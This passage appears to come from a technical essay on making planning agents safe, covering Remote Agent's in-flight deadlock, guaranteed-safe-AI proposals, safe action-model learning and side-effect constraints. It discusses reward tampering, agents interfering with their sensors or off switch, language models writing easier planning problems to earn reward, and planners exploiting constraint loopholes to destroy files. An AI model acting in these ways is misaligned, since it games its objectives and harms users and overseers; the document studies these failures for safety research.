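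Most of the failures came from grounding. Averaged over the three model sizes, 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the first phase missed an object or recorded it in the wrong place. A typical case was a small object, such as a fork, that blended into the tabletop. Only another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks, and no VirtualHome tasks, failed after the agent had a usable description. If an ALFWorld plan depends on ten facts from the camera, a 4.5% failure rate corresponds to about 99.5% accuracy per fact, assuming independent errors. At that accuracy, a plan that depended on 100 facts would start from a fully correct description about 63% of the time.

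The direct models got feedback after every action, but it didn't help them much. The 27-billion-parameter model had at least one action fail in about three quarters of the ALFWorld tasks, and it completed only about a quarter of those tasks. Knowing that an action failed is of limited use to an agent that can't work out a better plan from there.

### Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent, which could monitor its progress and replan, controlled a spacecraft for a few days in May 1999. The spacecraft was Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Operators on the ground sent goals, and a planner turned them into a plan. A component called the executive carried out and monitored the plan, and a third component diagnosed faults.

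*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes what Remote Agent's executive did when a task failed. It could try another method or request a recovery action from the diagnosis component. If it still couldn't continue, it dropped the plan, tried to put the spacecraft in a safe state, and requested a new plan. The team tested this in flight by simulating a camera switch stuck on. Remote Agent couldn't turn the camera off, so it made a new plan that left the camera running.

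Two years earlier, some of the executive's code had gone through a model checker. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that they rewrote about 3,000 lines of the executive's core code by hand as a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. The model checker, SPIN, then went through every order in which the model's tasks could run. Two of the properties they checked were that a task releases all its locks (its exclusive claims on parts of the spacecraft's state) before it ends, and that a task is stopped when something it relies on stops being true. SPIN found five errors, four of them cases where tasks running at the same time interfered with each other. The programmers thought that testing would probably have missed them.

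Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning, it was clear that it hadn't switched off the ion engine when it should have. Two tasks inside the executive were stuck:

1. The first task checked whether any new signal had arrived, found none, and was about to go to sleep until the next one.
2. Just before it went to sleep, the second task sent the signal.
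3. The first task went to sleep without having noticed it.
4. The second task waited for a reply that only the first task could send.

This is a deadlock, where each of two tasks waits for the other. To prevent it, the programmers needed to make checking and going to sleep a single step that no other task could interrupt. Havelund and colleagues had found the same mistake in a different part of the executive in 1997. The programmers wrote the faulty part after that work had ended, and nobody model-checked it. The 1997 work was a trial of model checking, and its team had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive.

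More than 300 hours of ordinary testing on the ground didn't catch the mistake because it showed up only with very unlucky timing. After the failure, Havelund's group decided to see how fast model checking could find it. Over a weekend, some of them picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and others built a model from these without being told where the error might be. By Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. Some of the group had already guessed what it was, because the code looked like the code from 1997.

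This is good evidence that model checking finds errors that testing misses, and that checking one part of a program reveals little about the part next to it. The planning guarantees would not have helped, because the fault was in the program that carried out the plan, and that program could fail even if the plan was correct and the action model accurate. The same program also monitored progress, so people on the ground had to notice that it had stopped. They could shut Remote Agent down with a single command, a precaution that didn't depend on Remote Agent working properly.

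The team ran a shorter scenario that Friday and completed the remaining test objectives. They had written a fix for the deadlock, but mission managers chose not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough. During the second run, some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, and Remote Agent's description of the spacecraft no longer matched the spacecraft's actual state. Nayak and colleagues report that the mismatch was harmless.

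### Guaranteed safe AI

The examples so far leave the error in the model unmeasured. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI systems to state it and include it in the proof. They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in such systems, and that developers should instead provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

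- A world model, which describes mathematically what happens in the world when the AI system does something.
- A safety specification, which states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

On the grid, the action model is a simple world model, "the agent is never on the staircase" is a safety specification, and a program that checks unsolvability certificates is a verifier. The main difference is that Dalrymple and colleagues' world model may be uncertain. It can contain probabilities, such as a one-in-ten chance that a lock jams. It can also list possible events without giving them probabilities, and the verifier must then prove that the specification holds in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this second approach for human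 behaviour, which is too complicated to predict accurately with a model that people can understand.

Suppose the world model allows the visitor to lock or unlock the door at any moment. The verifier can no longer prove that the agent will reach G, because the visitor might lock the door every time. It can still prove that the agent never ends up on the staircase, as long as nothing the visitor does could put it there. Including more possible behaviour in the model makes the guarantees more trustworthy but reduces the number of properties the verifier can prove.

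World models vary in reliability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from black-box simulators trained on data, to models fully audited by human experts, to models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. A single system can combine these, with a strict model of its own hardware and a looser one of the people around it.

They give a simple formula for what happens when the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error in the world model is at most ε per step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, then the chance that it really stays safe is at least

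(1 − ε)ⁿ

The same arithmetic applies here as for grounding. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 90% over 100 steps, but less than 0.01% over 10,000 steps. The system may well do much better, since the formula gives only a lower limit, but a limit that low is useless as a safety argument. The proof also can't supply the value of ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. That brings back some of the reliance on testing that the proposal was meant to reduce.

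Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that the guarantee accounts for uncertainty about the model. They also argue that an AI system that was dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because such a system might rely on a model that no human could read or audit. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and explicit assumptions are easier to check, but the guarantee still fails if they are wrong.

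### How much of the physical world can be proved safe?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs of this kind won't protect anyone from the most serious AI risks in the near future. Proofs are about symbols, and no engineered system in use today comes with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the landing software's code would not make it fail, but they didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, around 80% of the risk comes from sources other than software.

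Dickson adds that the most worrying risks are especially hard to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for example, would require predicting what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the particular body. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, enough to fill more than a thousand ordinary laptops. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also argues that biology is too hard to model in this way. The speaker supports verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

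One commenter on Dickson's essay replied that nobody had proposed to simulate whole bodies. The actual proposals are to prove narrower claims, such as that a DNA synthesis machine cannot produce certain known pathogens, which is much easier. But a machine proven to refuse everything on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on it.

Dickson also takes the advocates to be mostly promising a failure rate of zero. This is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dickson's stronger point is that such a limit is only as reliable as the model behind it, and nobody has a model of viruses or political persuasion that could support one.

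### Is complete verification impossible in principle?

Hasan (2026) raises a more abstract objection in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claiming that no verifier could approve all safe behaviour, even with unlimited computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "step left, step right" have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random moves almost certainly have high complexity, because the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

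Let P(x) mean that behaviour x complies with the safety policy. Hasan's theorem is that for any fixed, sound proof system, once n is large enough, the system can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose it could. Then one could write a short program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of this form, and prints the x that the proof is about. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log n digits to write. For large n, the program is shorter than n but still outputs x, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can do so.

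The theorem is correct, but it is about proving that x is complex. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the system can't prove K(x) > n on its own, so it can't prove K(x) > n together with P(x) either. This doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all the complex behaviours that comply with a policy. Take the policy "the agent's first action must not be 'open door'". Most sequences of a million random actions comply with it, and almost all of those have very high complexity. A verifier can approve every one of them by reading the first action, without proving that the sequence is complex.

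No verifier can settle every case of certain questions, such as whether an arbitrary program will run for ever. Whether this problem arises depends on what the policy requires the verifier to check, not on how complex the behaviour is.

Hasan recommends that each output come with its own proof of compliance, much like the plans and certificates described earlier. This is sensible advice, but it is in tension with the claimed result. Hasan defines certifying a behaviour as having a proof that the fixed system accepts, so if some compliant behaviours had no such proof, the advice could not be followed for them.

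### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt described here to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has run the programme since mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs first.

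ARIA has since changed its plans. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme redirected £18 million, originally set aside for fine-tuning AI models, to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, with AI agents doing much of the work. Ammann, who directs the programme and is one of Dalrymple's co-authors, now describes its aim as making society more resilient.

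The first area of application is cybersecurity. ARIA (2025) explained in November that the programme needs to have an effect sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. It also cited HACMS, an earlier US defence research programme, as proof that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure. Software also suits the method because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the machine it runs on, so there is much less to get wrong in the world model than with a biological virus or a crowd. This kind of verification already works in Dickson's example of the Mars lander.

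The programme still plans to work on physical systems, including the control of electricity grids. For these, Ammann wants software that continually checks whether observations fit the mathematical model and raises an alarm when they don't. This is execution monitoring applied to the world model itself. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a funding call open from 4 September to 31 October 2026, with decisions due by 30 November. The programme is due to end at the end of 2027.

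## Can an agent acquire its rules without taking invalid actions?

ARIA is paying for tools that help people write formal models because writing them by hand is slow and easy to get wrong. An agent could learn its action model instead, but learning from its own experience means trying actions that may fail, as with Patrascu's "try" rule. It can avoid this by learning from recordings of somebody else doing the task, if it has them. A 2017 method does this, and if the recordings are accurate and complete, every plan made with the learned model works under the true rules. However, the agent will sometimes find no plan when one exists.

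### Learning only from successes

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, consider agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a human body and probably couldn't replan if their first plan failed. Such robots can't experiment, so they have to learn from demonstrations, such as recordings of a human operator controlling them. Each demonstration lists the actions taken and the complete state before and after each one.

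Stern and Juba describe a state with variables that each have one value at a time. The variable "door", for example, is either "locked" or "open". For each action, their program does the following:

1. It collects every occurrence of the action in the demonstrations. If there are none, it leaves the action out of the model.
2. It takes as preconditions all the facts that held before the action every time.
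3. It takes as effects all the facts that were false before the action and true after it at least once.

If s is the state before an occurrence and s′ the state after it, this gives

learned preconditions = ⋂ s

learned effects = ⋃ (s′ \ s)

where the intersection and the union run over all the occurrences. An ordinary planner then uses the result like any other action model.

If the action once succeeded while a fact was false, that fact can't be a precondition. A fact that held every time may be a precondition or a coincidence, and the program keeps it in either case. Suppose the demonstrations contain two door openings:

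| Variable | Before opening 1 | Before opening 2 | Learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent | at B | at B | at B |
| key | in hand | in hand | in hand |
| door | locked | locked | locked |
| light | on | on | on |
| radio | on | off | none |

Only the door changed, so the only learned effect is "door open". The agent will not open a door in the dark, because nobody has shown it that this works. One demonstration with the light off would remove the extra precondition.

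An agent that opened the door in the dark would be guessing, because the two demonstrations would look the same in a building where the lock is electric and shares a circuit with the light. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no action model that is certain to be safe, given the same demonstrations, permits more than this one.

### Why the plans work

Stern and Juba call a learned action model safe if it permits an action only where the true rules permit it, and correctly predicts the result when it does. Their proof covers each condition separately.

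Every true precondition of an action held each time the action succeeded, so the learned list includes it. If all the learned preconditions hold, all the true ones do too, so the action is valid in the world.

Every effect the program learns for its predictions is a true effect, because only the agent's actions change anything in this setting. The program can still miss an effect. Suppose opening the door also switches on the light, but the light was already on in both demonstrations. The program misses this effect but learns "light on" as a precondition, so the agent will open the door only when the light is on, and the missed effect makes no difference. The same holds for any effect the program misses, because the fact must have been true before the action in every demonstration, which makes it a learned precondition.

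So tidying up a learned model by hand is risky. An engineer might delete "light on" from the preconditions because opening a door doesn't require light. The agent would then open the door in the dark and wrongly predict that the room stays dark.

The model permits only valid actions and predicts their effects correctly, so the induction from the soundness theorem applies and every plan works in the world. This is true for any number of demonstrations, although an agent with only one can do very little and an agent with none has no actions.

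A safe action model can still permit harmful actions. If the operator deletes files in the demonstrations, the agent can delete files too. Learned preconditions that are stricter than the true ones may offer some accidental protection. If every file the operator deleted had a second copy, and the recordings show this, the agent will require a second copy and leave the only copy of the thesis alone. But this protection disappears after one demonstration in which the operator deletes a file without a copy. As the demonstrations become more varied, the learned preconditions get closer to the true ones, which allow the agent to delete the thesis.

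Somebody also has to decide what to record. If every operator enters a code before opening the door, but the recordings have no variable for the code, the program can't learn that the door needs one. The method therefore only partly solves the qualification problem. It removes the need to judge which recorded facts matter, but it still misses any precondition that nobody thought to record.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

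The number of demonstrations affects how often the agent fails to find a plan. Stern and Juba assume that the demonstrations and the agent's future tasks are independent samples from the same source, as they would be if the operator had been handling a random selection of the agent's future work. They then show that this many demonstrations are enough:

m ≥ (2 ln d)|A|/ε · (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

- m is the number of demonstrations.
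- |A| is the number of actions, and |X| the number of variables.
- d is the largest number of values that any variable can take.
- ε is the share of solvable tasks for which the agent may fail to find a plan.
- δ is the chance that the demonstrations are so unrepresentative that the agent misses more than this share.

For example, with 20 actions, 30 yes-or-no variables (so d = 2), ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is about 277 and the second about 39.6, which gives about 11,000 demonstrations. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises this only to about 12,600, but halving ε doubles the original 11,000.

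The proof seems to slightly undercount the lists of preconditions that an action could have. It adds up the risk over all these lists, allowing d options per variable, one for each value. But a variable may also play no part in the preconditions, so there are d + 1 options. Juba and colleagues include the extra option in their later proof. With it, the 2017 argument requires about 13,300 demonstrations in this example.

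An ε of 10% makes the answer "no plan" unreliable. If 90 out of 100 tasks are solvable, the agent solves 81, misses 9, and correctly finds no plan for the other 10. Of its 19 "no plan" answers, 9 are wrong, or about 47%. Reducing this to 5% would require an ε of about 0.6%, for which the formula gives about 188,000 demonstrations.

An unsolvability certificate based on a learned model therefore doesn't show that a goal is out of reach for an agent with more demonstrations. It can still show that this agent will never end up on the staircase, because the agent takes only actions that its model permits, and the model predicts their effects correctly.

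Stern and Juba contrast their method with earlier work by Walsh and Littman, whose agent assumed its actions would work and learned from the failures. Walsh and Littman could limit the number of failures before the agent's planner became both sound and complete. Their method is probably better for an agent that practises in a simulator, because failures there do little harm and the agent ends up missing no plans. It is unsuitable for the robots in the bloodstream, where even a limited number of failures would be unacceptable.

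### One rule for every truck

The 2017 method treats each individual action separately. An example of a truck driving from A to B gives it no information about driving from B to C, and a model learned with eight blocks can't be used for nine. Juba and colleagues instead learn general rules with slots for objects, such as "drive truck t from x to y". In their small delivery problem, three demonstrations are enough to learn the correct rules for driving, loading and unloading. The 2017 method would need at least one example of each of ten individual actions.

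The new method also lowers the bound on how many demonstrations are needed. To miss at most 5% of tasks, allowing a 5% chance that the demonstrations are unrepresentative, it needs 324 for this problem. The 2017 formula gives about 5,900 for ten actions and two variables with up to four values. Adding trucks or places doesn't change the 324, because the number of rules stays the same.

General rules cause a new difficulty when one object fills two slots. Suppose an action takes two objects, and in the only demonstration both are the same ball, which turns red. The action might paint the first object, the second or both. An extended version of the method therefore permits the action on two different balls only if both are already red, so that the result is certain. Converting the learned rules into a form that ordinary planners can use may take exponential time.

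Juba and colleagues tested the basic version on twelve domains from past planning competitions. They fed it one recorded action at a time until the learned model matched the true one. It needed one demonstration in eleven domains and two in the twelfth, a car-parking problem. A competing program, FAMA, also found the true models but often needed more data. In a floor-painting problem with two robots, for example, FAMA needed 52 recorded actions, compared with 16 for the basic version.

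The bound is much higher than these results because it must hold for every possible source of demonstrations, including very repetitive ones. The test was also easy, because a planner with the true model produced the demonstrations, so they contained no mistakes. The experimenters stopped when the learned model matched the true one, a point that someone who doesn't know the true model can't recognise.

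### Rules with numbers

Many real preconditions involve quantities, such as fuel or the number of workers on a farm. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to these with a program called N-SAM. In one test problem, moving a worker to another farm requires at least one worker on the first farm. Suppose the demonstrations show this action with 2, 5 and 11 workers on the first farm. N-SAM then permits it for any number from 2 to 11, but not for 1 or 12.

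With several quantities, N-SAM permits an action inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the points where the action was observed. This is safe if the true preconditions are linear inequalities, such as "workers ≥ 1", all of which must hold, because if such conditions hold at two points, they hold everywhere on the line between them. N-SAM learns the action's effects by fitting linear equations to the values before and after the action.

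Mordoch and colleagues compared N-SAM with PlanMiner, which also learns numerical rules but doesn't guarantee that they are safe. The table's invalid-plans column gives PlanMiner's average for each problem. The other two columns give the share of valid action uses that each model permitted after learning from 80 demonstrations.

| Problem | Invalid plans, PlanMiner | Valid uses permitted, PlanMiner | Valid uses permitted, N-SAM |
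|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 31% | 100% | 64% |
| Depots | 4% | 100% | 36% |
| Farmland | 75% | 90% | 35% |
| Rovers | 36% | 86% | 44% |
| Sailing | 100% | 100% | 31% |

N-SAM produced no invalid plans in any of the problems. On Sailing, about 90% of the action uses that PlanMiner's model permitted were valid, but all its plans failed. One wrongly permitted action is enough to make every plan fail if every plan needs it, and a planner looking for a short plan will tend to use any shortcut that a missing precondition allows.

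PlanMiner usually solved more test tasks than N-SAM in Depots and Rovers, where N-SAM's caution hindered it. N-SAM solved more in Counters, Farmland and Sailing, although it permitted far fewer actions.

Some of the unnecessary preconditions resemble the one about the light. The demonstrations never included driving an empty truck, so N-SAM's rules didn't allow it. The rules also required a rover to carry equipment for analysing soil before the rover could send data about rocks. In a Minecraft problem where the goal was to make a pogo stick, every demonstrated action came before the pogo stick was made. N-SAM therefore made not having a pogo stick a precondition of every action, which left an agent that already had one unable to do anything.

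More demonstrations don't always solve this problem when preconditions involve numbers. Mordoch and colleagues show that if a precondition can be any linear inequality in two quantities, such as "the load is at most the limit", no method that learns from successes can guarantee both safety and a small share of missed tasks. The 2017 bound therefore has no equivalent for such rules. Rounding errors can also weaken the safety guarantee.

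### Recordings with mistakes in them

All these proofs assume that the recordings contain no errors. Real sensors introduce grounding errors, and the method is very sensitive to them. If the camera misses the key in the agent's hand while the agent opens a door, the recording shows a door opening without a key. The program then removes "agent has key" from the preconditions and never puts it back.

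More data makes this worse. If the camera misses the key in 1% of openings, and the errors are independent, the program has a 63% chance of dropping the precondition within 100 openings and is almost certain to drop it within 1,000. The agent will then push at locked doors without a key, which is the invalid action the method was supposed to prevent.

An obvious remedy is to drop a precondition only if it was missing more often than sensor errors can explain. Juba and colleagues believe, but don't prove, that this kind of extension is possible if the error rate is known for each fact, or is the same for all of them. The model would be safe only with high probability, since an unlucky run of errors could still remove a true precondition. They also think, again without proof, that learning a safe model is impossible if actions have random outcomes as well and the error rates are unknown and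 differ between facts, because the program can't distinguish a misread fact from one that merely tends to accompany the action.

Mordoch and colleagues list extensions of the method to partly observed states and random effects. They also mention NOLAM, which can learn from noisy demonstrations but doesn't guarantee that the resulting plans will work.

### Action models written by language models

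A language model can produce an action model without demonstrations by translating a description in ordinary English into PDDL, which a planner then uses to search for a plan. The planner rejects files with syntax errors, but it can't detect when a well-formed file describes the wrong problem.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, measured how often this goes wrong on four standard types of planning problem, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. They counted a translation as solved if the planner found a plan for it, and as faithful if it also matched a reference version of the task:

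| Method | Solved | Solved and faithful | Share of solved tasks with the wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P, a standard translation method | 35.5% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Training on solver success alone | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

With LLM+P, about one in five plans that the planner accepted solved a different problem from the one described. In about a third of these cases the rules for actions were wrong, and in nearly a third the goal was weaker than the one described. The rest left out constraints or confused one kind of object with another. On the grid, the rules might omit "agent has key" from the preconditions for opening the door. The planner would then return a shorter plan that skips the key, and a validator using the same rules would approve it.

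In the second row, the language model gets a reward whenever the planner succeeds. The planner succeeded on slightly more tasks than with LLM+P, but fewer of the results were correct, and weakened goals became the most common mistake. The model earns the same reward for writing an easier problem as for writing the right one. Replacing the reward with logic was meant to prevent this kind of failure, which recurs here because the model that writes the logic is itself rewarded.

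Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training one language model on three tasks: writing the translation, predicting whether the planner will succeed with it, and repairing it using the planner's error messages. Without the prediction task, the share of translations with the wrong meaning rose to 33.3%. This is surprising because the prediction task trained the model only on whether the planner succeeded, not on the intended meaning. The model's predictions also separated faithful translations from unfaithful ones fairly well. The result may not hold for less familiar problems, which often have no reference version to check against. The LLM+P figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may make fewer mistakes.

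In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of agents built on language models. They identified translation as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from natural language into PDDL had the right meaning. They gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty, which means that further studies are likely to produce quite different numbers.

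Comparing the language model's rules with recorded demonstrations can reveal unnecessary preconditions, since any demonstration in which an action succeeds without one shows that it isn't needed. The comparison can't reveal missing preconditions because, as Juba and colleagues point out, an action model with the correct effects and no preconditions fits every successful demonstration. Somebody has to notice the missing precondition in the text or see the action fail.

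## Does replacing a reward with a goal prevent harmful plans?

Even an agent with a perfect action model needs someone to choose its goal. Replacing the reward with a goal removes some of the incentives that make reward-trained agents misbehave. But a planner can still harm anything its goal leaves out, and if its action model covers its own sensors or off switch, it may plan to interfere with them.

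### The case for goals

Reward tampering means raising a reward by interfering with whatever calculates it. Suppose a computer next to the grid keeps count of the Q-learning agent's reward, and the agent can reach the keyboard. If a random keypress once adds 100 to the count, the agent's estimate for pressing keys goes up, just as its estimate for a move goes up when that move reaches G, because the learning rule uses the reward regardless of what produced it.

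A planner has no reward number to maximise. Before it acts, it tests its goal against the state it predicts. Suppose its action model contains an action "edit goal file", which replaces the stored goal "agent at G" with something that is already true. The planner searches for a plan that ends with "agent at G", and editing the file doesn't put the agent at G, so the action doesn't help achieve the goal.

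The other argument is that more reward is always better for an agent that maximises it, whereas a planner can stop at the first plan that works. Maximising reward led the agent with a bonus for picking up the key to do so for ever. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, call the planner's approach satisficing. Their agent accepts any plan that achieves its goal and meets its constraints. They chose this approach largely to save computing time, because an agent with a utility function, which ranks states from worse to better, may have to examine every plan to find the best one.

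### Freeing disk space

A planner that accepts any plan that achieves its goal will also accept a harmful one. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of scientific papers) without first copying them to tape. In another of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

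Suppose the disk in the example holds 1,000 megabytes, of which 905 are in use. The paper takes up 6 megabytes, and there are plenty of temporary files of half a megabyte each.

| Plan | Actions | The paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the paper | 1 | lost |
| Copy the paper to tape, then delete it | 2 | on tape |
| Delete 11 temporary files | 11 | on disk |

All three plans achieve the goal, so a satisficing planner may return any of them. It has no criterion for or against losing the paper. A breadth-first search finds the shortest plan first, which here is the plan that loses the paper.

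A cost-minimising planner will choose that plan every time. If each action costs 1, the backup doubles the cost of the plan and contributes nothing to the goal. Such a planner is an optimiser in the same sense as a reward-trained agent. Let c(a) be the cost of action a. Among plans that reach the goal, the planner minimises

c(a₁) + c(a₂) + … + c(aₙ)

A reward-maximising agent ranks these plans in the same order if it receives an undiscounted reward of −c(a) for each action and its run ends only at the goal. Calling the target a goal therefore doesn't change which plan ranks first.

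### Constraints on what a plan may disturb

Weld and Etzioni defined two kinds of constraint to protect things like the paper without giving the agent a complete theory of what people value.

The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make C false if it was true at the start. If w₀ is the starting state and w₁, …, wₙ are the states after each action, the plan must satisfy

if C is true in w₀, then C is true in every one of w₁, …, wₙ

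For the disk, their constraint is

dont-disturb(f is on tape or f is a file)

and it applies to each file f separately. The agent may delete a file that is on tape, but not one that exists only on disk. This constraint outranks the agent's orders, so if the agent can free the space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse.

The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started. If the constraint says that all of a user's files must be private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave that file public. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint of this kind, so these constraints never contradict each other.

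The second kind, restore(C), is weaker. The agent may make C false along the way, but C must be true again at the end unless the goal requires otherwise. An agent that unpacks compressed mail files to search them, for example, should compress them again afterwards. The planner first works out how to achieve the goal, then adds steps to restore what it changed. If it can't find a way to restore something, it gives up on that and moves on to the next.

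Weld and Etzioni admit that the planner may choose a method with side effects it can't undo, even when another method would have had none. They think this is rare in software and kitchens, where most actions are reversible. Another weakness is that a restore constraint only requires the agent to return things to their state when it received the current command. If the agent leaves a file uncompressed after one command, no later restore constraint will make it compress the file.

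### Disavow, confront, evade or refuse

To enforce a dont-disturb constraint, the planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. It works out under what condition, if any, each effect of the action would break the constraint. Deleting the paper makes "the paper is a file" false, which breaks the constraint if the paper isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

| Response | When it is available | What the planner does | Example |
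|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action as it is | The paper was already gone |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition | Makes sure the condition is false when it acts | Deletion is permanent only if the wastebasket is off, so the planner turns it on |
| Evade | The effect breaks the constraint only if some other fact is false | Makes that fact true | The planner copies the paper to tape |
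| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another way | The planner deletes temporary files instead |

In Weld and Etzioni's example, the planner can't disavow the deletion, because the paper exists, and can't confront it, because deletion is unconditional. It has to save the paper, either by copying it to tape or by refusing to delete it.

The test itself is quick, and its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. But constraints can rule out short plans and force the planner to search much further for a safe one, and in some cases the search may never end.

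### Emptying the file

The constraint has a loophole. If the action model also contains "empty file", which erases a file's contents but keeps the file, the planner can free the same 6 megabytes by emptying the paper. The paper is still a file, so "f is on tape or f is a file" remains true and the plan passes the planner's test.

Emptying the paper takes one action, while copying it to tape and then deleting it takes two. A planner that minimises the number of actions will therefore empty the paper if it is no longer allowed to simply delete it.

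An engineer could rewrite the constraint to say that the contents of every file must exist somewhere, but it would also have to distinguish between versions of a file. If the tape holds last month's draft and the action model records only that "the paper is on tape", the agent can delete this month's work. As in the qualification problem, nobody can be sure the list of constraints is complete. Omitting a constraint can be worse than omitting a precondition, because the action succeeds and does damage instead of failing in a way somebody may notice.

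Weld and Etzioni also considered telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. They point out that the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which is the search they had hoped to avoid by satisficing.

### Conditions that must never hold

Later work has made constraints of this general kind more practical. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of enforcing an avoid condition, a statement that must be false in every state the plan passes through, including the first. An avoid condition restricts a planner in roughly the way that a shield, a component that blocks dangerous actions, restricts a learned policy.

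The obvious way to enforce an avoid condition is to add "the avoid condition is false" to the goal and to the preconditions of every action. This gives the right plans in principle, but complicated avoid conditions can make the problem description far too large. A simpler method is to leave the action model unchanged and discard any state in which the avoid condition holds.

A third group of methods also looks for states from which the agent can't reach the goal without making the avoid condition true. For example, if the agent must never be on the staircase and a corridor leads only there, the planner can discard the corridor too, without exploring it.

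Steinmetz and colleagues tested these methods on problems such as running a lift with rules about which passengers may ride together, and making deliveries without using certain combinations of roads. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Method | Acceptable plan found (573 problems) | Proved that none exists (290 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Discarding forbidden states | 271 | 83 |
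| Best result with prediction | 279 | 139 |

Prediction helped a lot when no acceptable plan existed, but hardly at all when one did. The first case matters for safety because a person who has asked for something impossible needs to know that no acceptable plan exists. If the planner runs out of time instead, the person cannot tell whether to relax the rule or give the planner another hour.

Still, the planner avoids only what the condition covers. If the condition doesn't include "the paper is empty", none of these methods will protect the paper.

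### Counting what other agents can still do

A planner can look for side effects itself, so that people don't have to list every possible harm. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues note in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022) that goals can be incomplete in the same way as rewards. They define a side effect as any change the plan makes that isn't part of the goal, and propose three methods for reducing side effects.

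The first method minimises the number of facts that change, apart from those in the goal. It treats all facts alike, so a broken vase counts the same as a moved cup. It also fails in the disk example. Suppose the action model describes the paper with three facts: "is a file", "has text" and "is on tape". Emptying the paper changes only "has text", whereas copying it to tape and deleting the original changes all three, so an agent using this method would empty the paper.

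The second method looks at what other agents can still achieve afterwards. Somebody supplies a list of pairs, each with an agent i and a goal g that i might pursue, and a weight w(g, i) for each pair. The score of a plan is

the sum of w(g, i) over all pairs where i can no longer reach g

and lower is better. If "the author can print the paper" is on the list, emptying the paper gives a worse score than copying it to tape, because the author can restore the paper from the tape.

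The third method asks whether the other agents' existing plans still work, so that they don't have to replan.

Klassen and colleagues illustrate the last two with a robot truck in the Canadian wilderness. The truck has to reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. Driving straight to the factory cuts the animals off from all three, but the truck can also clean up to three cells. In one plan with cleaning, the beaver can reach the tree but not the wood, and the raccoon can reach the fountain only by a new route. This plan blocks one of the animals' three goals and breaks two of their three plans.

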